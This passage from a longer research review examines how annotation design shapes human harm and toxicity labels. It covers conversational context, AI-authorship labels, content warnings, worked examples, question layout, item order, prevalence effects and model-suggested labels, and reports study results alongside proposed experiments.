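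Context seems to have made a greater difference in longer threads. It lowered the share of tweets labeled abusive from 20.0% to 11.6% when there was one earlier tweet, a threshold shift of −0.36, and from 14.1% to 6.2% when there were six or more, a shift of −0.47. Menini and colleagues mention only the percentages with context, which exaggerate the effect of length because tweets deep in a thread were less likely to seem abusive even without context.

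Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, scored 10,000 comments by the share of raters who called each one toxic. When raters saw the previous comment, the score fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. When the scores were converted to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of comments kept the same label.

The apparent leniency is partly an artefact of the number of raters. Ten raters scored each comment without context and five scored it with context, and a group of ten is more likely to include someone who objects. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of calling a comment toxic, whether or not they see the context. The score with context would then be lower than the score without it for about 31% of such comments and higher for about 21%.

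Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in the overall rate. Suvarna and colleagues had a language model write harmful and benign conversations around existing posts. With this context, labels tended to shift towards "toxic" for posts about Muslims, Black people and women, and towards "non-toxic" for posts about the other groups. The overall share of posts labelled toxic was 40.0% both with and without context.

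Context also changes judgments of requests to AI systems. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes CASE-Bench, a benchmark that pairs each of 450 requests with one context meant to make it safe to answer and another meant to make it unsafe. Twenty-one annotators judged each combination of request and context. In three of the 45 categories, including the promotion of social stereotypes, their judgments didn't differ significantly between the two contexts. They considered requests in a fourth category, child-related crimes, unsafe in both.

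The conversation gives annotators relevant information, so most of these changes are not framing effects. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), for example, a comment could look hateful alone but turn out to be a reply condemning someone else's hate. Labels made with context better describe what people meant. But they can be poor training data for a classifier that will see only single comments, because its input lacks the information needed to distinguish abusive uses of a swear word from other uses.

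Replacing human annotators with AI ones may change the effect of context. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reanalyzed Xenos and colleagues' comments and measured how much more often raters flagged a reply when the comment before it was toxic. For people, the ratio was 2.48 when they saw only the reply and 3.36 when they saw both comments. For Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, it fell from 1.46 to 1.24. Haiku seems to have judged toxic replies partly by contrast with the preceding comment, because when it saw both, it flagged 73% of toxic replies that followed a civil comment and 69% of those that followed a toxic one. Showing the preceding comment to both kinds of annotator could therefore make their labels diverge.

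### Telling raters that an AI wrote the text

Annotators who rate a chatbot's answers usually know that a machine wrote them, while those who rate social media posts tend to assume a human author. Experiments that vary the stated source of identical texts have mostly measured quality, trust or agreement instead of harm.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) report the largest relevant effect in *Label Over Logic?*. They randomly assigned 505 people to read news comments with one of four source labels or no label, and to rate how logical each comment was on a five-point scale. Comments with faulty reasoning averaged 3.35 when the label named a human author and 2.53 when it named an AI. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label.

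The "human" label made people more generous, while the "AI" label changed little. Faulty comments with no label averaged 2.40, slightly below those with the AI label, so the difference between the two labels does not show a prejudice against AI. Without the unlabeled group, the researchers could not have known which label caused the difference. Participants told that a person had written the comments also finished faster, so they may have examined the arguments less carefully.

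Other studies found smaller effects or none. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated advice 0.21 standard deviations lower on emotional empathy when they believed an AI had written it. *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) reports that participants thought less of the creator when they believed AI was involved, but judged the content no differently. But raters in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) strongly preferred texts labeled "Human Generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

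Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, used material closer to harmful content. Their 122 Spanish-speaking participants rated their agreement with statements about men and women, half of them biased suggestions from Google's autocomplete. Telling participants that some statements came from AI didn't significantly change their agreement with the biased ones. But participants never learned which statements those were, so this was a much weaker cue than a label on each item. The ratings also don't measure perceived harm, because someone can disagree with a sexist statement without finding it harmful.

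Research on moral judgment suggests that an AI label could make content seem less bad. *Perceptions of violations by artificial and human actors* took 18 scenarios in which a person does something wrong and replaced the person with an artificial agent. People were more likely to consider the act not wrong, or wrong in a different way, when the agent did it. *For Me or Against Me?* cites findings that discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage than discrimination by a person. These studies concern actions, and people may judge offensive text differently.

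An AI label could therefore make raters stricter, because they trust the author less, or more lenient, because they see no malice behind the words. Testing this would require showing raters the same texts with a human label, an AI label and no label, and asking directly about harm. The test should also vary the definition raters are given. One part of Kern and colleagues' definition of "hateful" requires an intent to humiliate. Under that requirement, a rater who believes a machine wrote an insult might reasonably say it isn't hateful, while still expecting it to hurt whoever reads it.

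## Content warnings

Projects add content warnings for the annotators' sake, to let them know that the material may upset them. The warnings aren't meant to influence ratings, but describing an image as "sensitive" also hints at how to rate it.

### How projects warn annotators

In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design annotation and red-teaming tasks with distressing content, mostly for the crowdwork platforms Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. One had heard from a worker that the content gave him post-traumatic stress disorder. Another remembered emails from workers who had felt unprepared and wanted a warning at the start.

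Some studies warn people before they accept the work. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) listed the risk of "feeling targeted or potentially hurt" by the comments in its Mechanical Turk notice, and its consent form repeated that the comments could be toxic. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) put an adult content warning on its task of rating Reddit comments for offensiveness. Mechanical Turk's setting for such content hides the task from some workers, so they can't decide for themselves whether to take it.

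Other warnings are in the task description or instructions, and their wording varies a lot. Among the designers Qian and colleagues interviewed, one listed only keywords such as "toxicity" and "minority groups", another said there might be "sensitive or controversial material", and a third warned that the task could cause "fear and depression". Designers often kept warnings vague because they worried about putting workers off or biasing their answers.

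Many projects also let annotators stop. The students who labeled comments for *AustroTox* (2024), a dataset of offensive Austrian German, knew they could quit without consequences if they felt overwhelmed. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), contractors paid by the hour could divide their time between rating toxic text and other work, or opt out altogether, and some did opt out. The right to quit is worth less when workers lose pay by using it, as in the case of one designer who told Qian and colleagues that workers could quit at any time without harming their standing but would not be paid.

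### "Show sensitive content"

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) used nearly all of these measures for DIVE, the dataset of AI-generated images that Wang and colleagues used to compare harm to self with harm to others. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited only Prolific members who had opted in to studies with harmful content. Raters then read instructions and went through a tutorial with sample images, partly so they could judge whether they were comfortable continuing. They could leave at any point.

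For each of about 50 prompt-image pairs, the rater at first saw only the prompt. To see the image, they had to switch on a button labeled "Show sensitive content". They could also skip the pair.

The prompt was often a poor guide to what the button would reveal, because the images came from a contest to find harmless-looking prompts that made image models produce harmful pictures. One of the violent images, for example, came from the prompt "Children in car". The button was the same for every pair, so the word "sensitive" didn't help raters tell the images apart either. If the word affected the ratings, it may have affected them across the whole dataset. Rastogi and colleagues had no comparison group with a neutral button, so DIVE can't show whether the word had an effect.

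The rules for excluding careless raters may also have affected who remained. Each rater was asked to rate 55 pairs, including five harmless ones that served as attention checks, and Rastogi and colleagues classified anyone with fewer than 45 annotations as low quality. If skipped pairs didn't count as annotations, a rater who skipped more than ten would have been left out of the main results for using the button as intended. This rule and a similar one for the attention checks together excluded only 20 raters, so few people can have been affected. But the raters who skip most may be those who find the images most disturbing.

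### Effects on distress and avoidance

Most research on warnings measures how people feel. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of 12 studies. The effect sizes in the table come from the 2022 preprint, which Life in Mind summarizes under the same title. The number of studies for each outcome comes from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*.

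| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (*d*) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Emotional response to the material | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding the material | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Warnings made people more anxious before they saw the material, but had almost no effect on how much it upset them. One series of experiments is especially relevant to borderline content because it used ambiguous and neutral photos. *Trigger Warnings in the Classroom* (Gavac, 2020) lists the pooled results for 1,600 people. Warnings raised anxiety by 1.36 standard deviations before the photos, but their effect on the change in anxiety afterwards was only 0.12.

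*A nervous wait* (Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister, 2023) reports three newer studies of something close to DIVE's button, the blur and warning that Instagram puts over some images and that users can click away. In these studies, the screens also made people anxious beforehand without softening their reactions to the images. DIVE's raters went through a similar step about 50 times in an average of 37 minutes. Bridgland and colleagues noted that the studies they reviewed measured effects at a single point in time, so small effects could add up unnoticed.

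Some studies found that warnings had no effect on whether people avoided the content, and others found that warnings made people more likely to look under certain conditions. In a later study, 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary of the warnings they saw over seven days. The warnings rarely led them to avoid the content, according to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025).

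These results better predict whether people will press a button during an experiment than whether they will sign up, because everyone in an experiment has already agreed to take part. A notice at recruitment can turn people away before a researcher has any data on them.

### Could a warning change the rating itself?

A warning could make an annotator stricter, either through priming or as a demand characteristic. It could also make an annotator more lenient, because someone who expects a mutilated body and sees a bruised arm may be relieved and rate the picture as milder than they would have without the warning.

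Content warnings could change judgments of harm even though they have almost no effect on emotional responses, because people can calmly judge a slur to be very harmful. If a warning lowered the threshold for harm by 0.10, the upper end of the interval for emotional responses, a prevalence of 30% would rise to roughly 34%. But warnings could affect judgments of harm more than they affect distress.

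Warnings can change other judgments more. *Trigger warnings reduce appreciation of visual art, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Jones, Bridgland and Bellet in which 213 people each rated six artworks, some with a warning. When the art came with a warning, people found it less attractive and less pleasant, and reported more sadness, anger and anxiety. Jones suggested that the effect was larger than in earlier studies because art is more open to interpretation than something like a frightening film clip. If so, warnings may affect ratings of ambiguous posts and images more than ratings of obvious abuse.

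The art warnings also gave viewers information. One painting, Gérôme's *Phryne before the Areopagus*, carried the label "content warning: sexual assault", while the comparison group saw only the artist's name and the year. The label gave viewers who hadn't thought of the scene as an assault a reason to see it that way. A specific warning could similarly give annotators part of the answer, particularly if its categories match those on the rating form.

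*Trigger warning*, a student thesis by Griffin, comes closest to testing how content warnings affect harm judgments. Griffin had 128 Mechanical Turk workers read thirteen passages and gave half of the workers a warning before each of the middle seven. In the final three passages, the workers who had seen warnings rated a passage and an email containing microaggressions (subtle racial slights) as less discriminatory than the other workers did, but rated a mildly distressing passage as more discriminatory.

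Workers who were used to warnings may have taken a passage without one to be safe. That would explain the two lower ratings but not the higher one. With about 64 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, and would usually have missed a much smaller one. Its results are weak evidence for an effect in either direction.

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) had Mechanical Turk workers sort blurred and unblurred images into categories such as "graphic content" and "safe for general audiences". A blur that workers couldn't remove lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points at medium strength and 27 at full strength. When workers could remove the blur, accuracy didn't differ significantly from accuracy with no blur. This is mildly reassuring about DIVE's design, since raters could reveal the whole image.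 But Das and colleagues tested blurring, not warnings, and they excluded ambiguous images, whose labels a warning would be most likely to change.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned annotators to work with or without a content warning and then compared their harm labels. Li, Papay and Klinger tested language models with a version of their offensiveness instruction that included a warning, but didn't report results for people.

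### Who leaves, and what they skip

Warnings can also change a dataset without affecting anyone's judgment. Suppose 100 annotators would each rate the same posts. The 20 most sensitive would call half of the posts harmful, and the other 80 would call a quarter of them harmful. Prevalence across all their answers would be

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%

If a warning leads the 20 sensitive raters to leave, prevalence falls to 25%. This looks the same as a 0.15 rise in everyone's threshold, even though the raters who stayed didn't change any of their ratings.

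Labels on borderline posts can change more. If all 20 sensitive annotators and 32 of the other 80 would call a post harmful, they make up a 52% majority when everyone stays, but the share falls to 40% once the 20 have left. If the project takes the majority vote of five randomly chosen annotators, the chance of a "harmful" label drops from 54% to 32%.

The two effects could also cancel each other out. If the warning drove away the sensitive fifth and lowered everyone else's threshold by 0.15, prevalence would return to 30%. A team that compared only prevalence would conclude that its warning had no effect.

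Letting annotators skip individual items has a similar effect. Suppose annotators would call 30% of the items harmful, but skip a fifth of those and a twentieth of the rest. Of every 1,000 items, they label 240 harmful and 665 not harmful, so "harmful" makes up 26.5% of the completed labels. Passing skipped items to other annotators fills the gaps, but the new labels for the most upsetting items then come from people willing to look at them.

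The most sensitive annotators may not be the ones who leave after a content warning. *Is forewarned forearmed?* (Bridgland, 2021) found evidence that warnings may be least likely to deter vulnerable people, such as those with mental health concerns. If warnings instead put off people who find the topic dull or unpleasant, the remaining annotators could be stricter than the original group. People who are easily upset also don't necessarily have a low threshold for calling something harmful.

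The wording of a content warning may influence which annotators decline to take part. A notice that mentions the risk of "feeling targeted" is most relevant to people who have been targets of abuse. If they decline, the project loses the annotators who may know most about the content. Suvarna and colleagues found that members of a targeted group disagreed with outsiders on more than a quarter of posts, which suggests that losing these annotators could change many labels.

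### Why projects should warn people anyway

Consent is a better argument for warnings than the common claim by advocates that they help people prepare emotionally. The meta-analysis gives little support for that claim. People can't meaningfully agree to look at violent images for pay if they don't know the job involves them. The consent argument would hold even if warnings changed labels, just as a project must pay its annotators even if payment changes who applies. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Bridgland still uses warnings in her own classes but tells students that a warning won't change how the material makes them feel.

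To consent, annotators need clear information and a real chance to refuse, but they don't need to see the word "sensitive" above every item. Since warnings make people anxious, repeating one 50 times may be bad for annotators. Research described in PsyPost's *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* suggests that vague warnings may cause more negative outcomes than detailed ones.

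Leaving out the warning may not even protect the data. One designer told Qian and colleagues that workers who hadn't been adequately warned gave short, vague answers more often, possibly because they were paying less attention.

### Measuring the effect without removing the warning

Researchers could test content warnings without an uninformed control group by giving everyone the same full description at recruitment and the same right to skip items or leave with full pay, then varying only the later reminders. In a study like DIVE, half the raters might see a button that reads "Show sensitive content" and half a button that reads "Show image". Each rater should see the same button throughout, because someone who sees both could take "Show image" to mean that the picture is safe.

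Before introducing the buttons, the researchers could have everyone rate the same mild items. These ratings would show whether the people who later left or skipped many items were stricter from the start. They would also make it easier to detect a small change in the ratings of those who stayed. Without these baseline ratings, an experiment that compares one average score per person would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

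The researchers should record skips separately from careless or missing answers, and note where each person left. They should compare everyone assigned to each button, including those who left, because comparing only those who finished would mix changes in judgment with changes in who stayed.

This design can't measure the effect of the recruitment notice, because everyone gets the same one. To measure it, researchers could compare two honest notices, one brief and one detailed, and count how many people accept each. They could also ask Prolific members who have opted in to harmful content, and members who haven't, to label mild items. A difference between the two groups would suggest that the opt-in filter changes the labels, though the difference might be larger or smaller for the violent images that the second group has chosen not to see.

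## Examples, the order of questions and suggested labels

Besides a definition, annotators usually see a few worked examples and answer questions in a set order. Some also see a label that a model has already filled in. Task designers rarely intend any of this to change what counts as harmful.

### Worked examples

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined how closely people follow the examples in their instructions. They studied 14 datasets that test language understanding, mostly through question answering. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions that averaged about eight examples. For each dataset, Parmar and colleagues identified the most common short word pattern in the examples, such as "How long" followed by a verb.

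On average, 72.7% of a dataset's examples shared one pattern, and 60.5% of the questions crowdworkers then wrote had the same pattern. In a set of questions about the duration of events, all the examples used "how long", as did 87.6% of the collected questions, although "for how much time" would also have worked. Parmar and colleagues compared questions collected with and without examples for two of the datasets, and found that the pattern was much rarer without examples. The task itself could still explain some of the similarity.

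Models trained on such data learned the pattern along with the task. When the smaller models trained only on questions with the pattern, they scored 55.9 on test questions that had it and 42.2 on those that didn't. After training on all the questions, they scored 56.4 and 52.4.

These were writing tasks, where annotators can easily come up with the next question by copying the form of an example. Harm raters don't write anything, so any effect of examples on their labels is an inference from these tasks. The most likely equivalent is that raters compare each item with the examples and give similar items the same label.

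The tutorial that Kern and colleagues used shows how examples might mislead annotators. Every tweet it presented as hate speech contained a slur, although its definition also covers hatred expressed without one. An annotator who learned mainly from the tweets might look for slurs and miss a polite post arguing that a religious minority has no place in the country. The tutorial did guard against the opposite mistake, treating every use of a slur as hate speech, by including an anti-racist tweet that repeated one. All the annotators saw the same tweets, so we can't tell from their labels whether the choice of examples mattered. Sap and colleagues did vary the examples between groups, but they changed the rest of the guidance too.

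A direct test would give two groups of annotators the same definition but different examples, one set with slurs and the other including polite hostility. If annotators treat examples as templates, the groups should differ mainly on polite posts. The researchers would need to match the two sets for severity, because annotators can also infer from a mild insult marked "harmful" that the threshold is low. Annotators who become stricter after reading it are following the instructions, so the change is a definition effect.

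Adding more examples may not be enough. In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was *more* common in the crowdworkers' questions than in the examples, and those datasets had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each annotator a different random selection from a varied pool. For harm ratings, this would turn a bias that all annotators share into differences between annotators, whose effect shrinks when a project averages their answers. Annotators might then agree less, even though the averaged labels had improved.

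### When one answer saves a question

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, tested different ways of asking for several labels per item, using hate speech and offensive language. Slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, report that 1,007 people on Prolific each labeled the same 20 tweets. Some chose between "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on one screen. Others answered yes-or-no questions, and their first answer determined whether they saw a second. Half of each group could also answer "don't know".

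Kern and colleagues quote the results. The last column adds the two labels together.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| Hate speech first, then offensive if "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensive first, then hate speech if "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

Asking about hate speech before offensive language lowered the threshold for the hate speech label by 0.19 compared with the reverse order. Asking about offensive language before hate speech raised the threshold for giving a tweet either label by 0.27 compared with the single screen.

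Annotators who wanted to finish quickly could have produced both differences. When the hate speech question came first, answering "yes" ended the work on that tweet, and annotators labeled more tweets as hate speech. When the offensive language question came first, answering "no" ended the work, and more tweets received neither label. Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting, and Beck (2025) warns in *Improving Annotation Quality* that it can affect annotation too. Asking about offensive language first also gave annotators no way to label a tweet hateful if they didn't find it offensive. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues' data suggest that people sometimes want to do this.

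### Five layouts for the same tweets

The next experiment removed the incentive to skip. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts. Each layout collected three answers to each question for each of the 3,000 tweets. The definitions and examples were identical across layouts, so any difference in the labels counts as an error rather than an effect of the definitions. The table shows shifts relative to the single screen, and positive numbers mean a lower threshold.

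| Layout | Hate speech | Shift | Offensive | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, select all that apply | 26.8% | – | 51.6% | – |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 0.08 | 58.8% | 0.18 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 0.04 | 58.5% | 0.17 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 33.5% | 0.19 | 54.4% | 0.07 |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 0.15 | 59.0% | 0.19 |

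The largest shift was 0.19 for both labels. That is more than the 0.12 estimated for Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines, and about two thirds of the effect of telling annotators that an author was probably Black.

Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. It produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Some annotators may have ticked only one box when both applied. Seeing the two categories side by side may also have led people to exaggerate the difference between them. The "hate speech" button always came first, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a version with the options reversed.

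The order of the two screens mattered much less than in the 2022 experiment. Annotators labeled 29.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second, a shift of 0.04, compared with 0.19 in 2022. Both questions always appeared this time, so the smaller shift fits the idea that skipping caused much of the earlier difference, though the two experiments also used different tweets.

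Even the smaller difference may be due to chance. Kern and colleagues report it as highly significant (t = 5.93), but a simple comparison of that many independent answers would give a t of only about 2. The answers also weren't independent, because each person labeled about 50 tweets. If differences between annotators explained 3% of the variation in labels, as they did in the 2022 experiment, the gap of 1.4 points is less than two standard errors. The gap of 6.7 points between the lowest and highest rates of hate speech is more than six standard errors, so the broader finding that layout affects labels is secure.

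Majority labels also differed between layouts. Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of layouts ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of that disagreement would have occurred without any change in layout, because a majority label from three people is unstable. A second group using the same layout would have shown how much.

### What the models learned

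Kern and colleagues then used the labels from each layout to train BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt for classification. They trained on 2,250 tweets and tested on 750, kept every individual answer, and averaged the results of ten training runs.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful answers and the share of harmless answers that the model predicts correctly. On test answers from all five layouts combined, it ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. Models trained on the single-screen labels did worst at predicting offensive language.

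Models did no better on test labels collected with the same layout as their training labels, but the choice of test layout had a clear effect on all the models' performance. For example, labels from the single screen were harder than average to predict for offensive language and the easiest to predict for hate speech.

The missing advantage is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which a classifier scored 100% on labels from its own instrument and 89% on labels from another. That classifier had learned its labels perfectly, and the threshold had moved by 0.3, whereas here the largest shift was 0.19 and the labels were much noisier. Balanced accuracy also barely changes with small shifts, because a model with a slightly lower threshold catches more harmful tweets but wrongly flags more harmless ones, which leaves the average about the same. Kern and colleagues' second measure, the area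 under the ROC curve, depends only on how the model ranks the tweets, which a uniform threshold shift doesn't change.

Two models with similar scores can therefore produce different predictions. For offensive language, predictions from the model trained on single-screen labels agreed with those from the other four models at an alpha of 0.68 to 0.75, while the other four models' predictions agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. A company that chose the single-screen layout to save clicks would have got a noticeably different filter. For hate speech, alpha was between 0.75 and 0.84 for every pair of models, and no layout stood out.

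### Later in the session

In two of the layouts, people went through all their tweets once for one label and then again for the other. They used both labels less often on the second pass. Use of the hate speech label fell from 33.5% when it came first to 31.8% when it came second, and use of the offensive language label fell from 59.0% to 54.4%. Kern and colleagues suggest that people were tired or bored, but did not test this.

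Beck summarizes a follow-up analysis, which found that annotators became less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive as they progressed through the task. The effect was statistically significant but small. Fatigue could explain it if tired people click "no" by default. Annotators might also have learned to apply the definitions more narrowly, or become so used to the content that mild insults no longer seemed worth flagging. They were reading far more abuse than most people see online, since only 14% of the 3,000 tweets had been unanimously labeled "neither" in an earlier project.

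### The item before

In a contrast effect, an item seems less like the ones before it than it would on its own, so a rude comment looks milder after a death threat. In assimilation, the item seems more like the ones before it. A common explanation is that contrast occurs when people use the earlier item as a standard of comparison, and assimilation when they treat both items as part of the same thing. For example, assimilation might reasonably lead an annotator who has just read three threats in one thread to take an ambiguous fourth comment as another threat.

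The 2022 experiment found some evidence of contrast. Eckman and colleagues report that annotators labeled a group of moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after less hateful tweets, but only 33% of the time after more hateful ones. That is a threshold shift of 0.47, more than twice the largest effect of layout on hate speech labels. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used only 20 tweets, and the slides describe the results as preliminary and give no margin of error.

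Annotators were less strict after the more hateful tweets, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the hostile priming experiments. If reading hostile material simply brought hostility to mind, they should have been stricter.

Beck recommends showing items in random order. If each annotator gets a different order, every item follows harsh items for some people and mild items for others, and the effects largely cancel out in the merged label. If everyone gets the same order, as in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, comparisons between groups remain fair, but the items shown before each item still affect its label.

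Random order conflicts with active learning, which aims to save money by using the model to select the items people label next. These are usually the items that are hardest for the model, so later annotators may see long runs of borderline cases. Project teams can reduce the problem by using the model to select a batch and then shuffling it, perhaps with some randomly selected items mixed in.

### When harmful cases become rare

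Contrast with previous items could also build up over a session. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when the thing people are looking for becomes rarer.

In one study, 48 Harvard students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces belonged to someone who was a threat. For half of the students, 50% of the faces were threatening throughout. For the rest, the share fell from 50% to 6% between the 200th face and the 350th. These students began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless. The other group's judgments stayed the same.

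Another study is closer to annotation because it used text. It asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals, which other people had rated as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. When unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't report overall percentages that could be converted into a threshold shift.

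The effect was hard to suppress in the simplest task, where people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, people called more purple dots blue, even when the researchers had told them that blue dots would become rarer, or had told them to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became *more* common, people called fewer of the intermediate dots blue.

Later research found that feedback can reverse this effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot experiment online, with 51 people in the analysis, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people widened their idea of blue, as before. When the computer told them after each dot whether they were right, they narrowed it. In both cases, their measured threshold for calling a dot blue moved, while d′,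 a measure of how well they could tell blue dots from the others, stayed about the same.

The reversal makes sense if people try to correct their mistakes. Suppose someone misjudges 16% of harmful items and 16% of harmless ones. If half of 1,000 items are harmful, they make 80 misses and 80 false alarms. If only 100 are harmful, they make 16 misses and 144 false alarms. With feedback, they then learn mostly that they have said "harmful" too often. Without feedback, they notice only that they say "harmful" less often than before, and may start looking harder for harmful items.

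Further results also suggest that the widening is less general than the original paper implied:

- In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, the widening without feedback was too weak to be statistically significant. The narrowing with feedback did replicate.
- Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to studies of body size in which the effect appeared for judgments of women but not of men.
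- On the website of FORRT, an organization that promotes replication, a researcher wrote in March 2026 that he had reproduced the first dot study but that his student had failed to replicate it online. This is an informal report without published data.

Albrecht and Spektor also describe 2022 work by Levari that helps explain the effect. People seem to judge an item partly by how it ranks among the items they have seen. If severe cases disappear, a borderline case moves up the ranking and looks worse. When Levari made the few remaining cases more extreme, the effect shrank or vanished.

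### Queues full of harmful items

Harmful content is rare in ordinary traffic, so finding examples by labeling a random sample would be expensive. Projects often use keywords or an existing classifier to collect more harmful posts. Annotators then work through a queue in which half of the posts may be harmful.

If harm judgments behave like judgments of dots, those annotators will be more lenient on borderline posts than people who see ordinary traffic. Suppose the queue raises their threshold by 0.2. If they would otherwise have labeled 30% of a set of posts harmful, they would now label only 23% harmful. A classifier trained on their labels would learn the higher threshold and let more borderline posts through.

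When a project estimates how common abuse is, it can correct the mix of posts by giving each harmful post less weight. But weighting can't recover the labels that annotators would have given borderline posts in a different queue.

The evidence for this leniency is indirect. Levari and colleagues increased prevalence only in the experiment with dots, and they did so during the session. A queue that is full of abuse from the start may have no further effect once annotators have settled in, as in the groups for whom prevalence stayed at 50%. Beck found that annotators used the labels less as they went on, which fits the prediction, but fatigue could also explain it. A cleaner test would mix the same 100 borderline posts into two queues, one with 5% obviously harmful posts and one with 50%, and compare how annotators label them.

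Many annotation projects mix in test items with known answers and tell annotators when they get one wrong. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that such feedback could make annotators less likely to flag borderline posts when harm is rare, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless test posts can counter this, because annotators then hear about both kinds of mistake equally often. Feedback also requires a correct answer, so it suits prescriptive annotation better than descriptive annotation.

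Levari's later work suggests keeping a few severe cases in the queue for comparison when the rest of the content becomes milder. The drawback is that annotators would have to read abuse that the project doesn't otherwise need.

### Labels suggested by a model

To save time, a project can have a model label each item first and ask people only to confirm or correct the label. Kern and colleagues expected this practice to spread, and warned that annotators might rely on the suggestion instead of judging for themselves. This is a form of anchoring, in which an initial value pulls later judgments towards it. Beck's review cites several studies in which suggestions made annotation faster but made people too ready to accept them. It also cites evidence that anchoring is stronger under time pressure.

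Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested which conditions make people correct a wrong suggestion. Crowdworkers checked suggested labels for emissions data, believing that an AI had produced the labels. The researchers had prepared the labels themselves so they could control where the mistakes were. They varied whether the suggestions on the first three screens were all correct or all wrong, whether anyone who flagged a mistake also had to supply the correct value, and whether accuracy earned extra pay.

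Having to supply a correction made people leave more wrong suggestions in place. Extra pay had no consistent effect, and seeing three screens of bad suggestions early on did not reliably make people more careful. Participants who were more skeptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer mistakes through. Those who spent longer on the task were also more accurate overall, but they changed more labels that had been right.

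Suggestions might influence harm ratings more than emissions data. A careful person can check an emissions figure against the source, but an annotator rating a borderline joke may have nothing to check and can accept either label in good conscience. However, people may also hold firmer opinions about jokes than about emissions, which could make them harder to sway.

The threshold model can be used to estimate how large the effect of suggested labels could be. Suppose annotators overrule a suggestion only if they perceive the item's severity as at least 0.3 standard deviations on the other side of their threshold. They will then accept "harmful" for items down to 0.3 below the threshold and "safe" for items up to 0.3 above it. If prevalence is 30% without suggestions, about a fifth of all answers fall in this range. A model that labeled all of those items harmful would raise prevalence to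 41%, and one that labeled them all safe would lower it to 20%. Requiring a written reason for every change would probably widen the range, as the need to supply corrections did in the emissions task.

Agreement between annotators would rise at the same time, because they would all accept the same suggestions. Beck criticizes studies that used high agreement as evidence that suggestions don't reduce quality.

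Suggested labels can also make the model that produced them look more accurate than it is. Suppose people working alone would agree with a model on 850 of 1,000 items. If the same people instead review the model's labels and accept half of the 150 they would have disagreed with, the model appears to be right 92.5% of the time instead of 85%. Measuring the model's accuracy therefore requires some items that people have labeled without seeing its answers.

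To measure directly how suggested labels affect harm ratings, researchers could randomly assign annotators to three groups and show them the same borderline posts with the suggestion "harmful", the suggestion "safe" or no suggestion. The group without suggestions is needed to measure the effect of each label separately, since one may have a stronger effect than the other. Annotators who fear missing something dangerous may accept "harmful" more readily than "safe". In that case, even a model that errs equally in both directions would push the final labels towards "harmful".

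## Effects on preference data

Annotators who choose between two responses don't have to decide whether either one is harmful, so they apply no cutoff for harm that a cue could shift. Some of the effects that change yes-or-no labels therefore don't change comparisons, and the mathematics of reward models makes it possible to work out which ones.

### What cancels in a comparison

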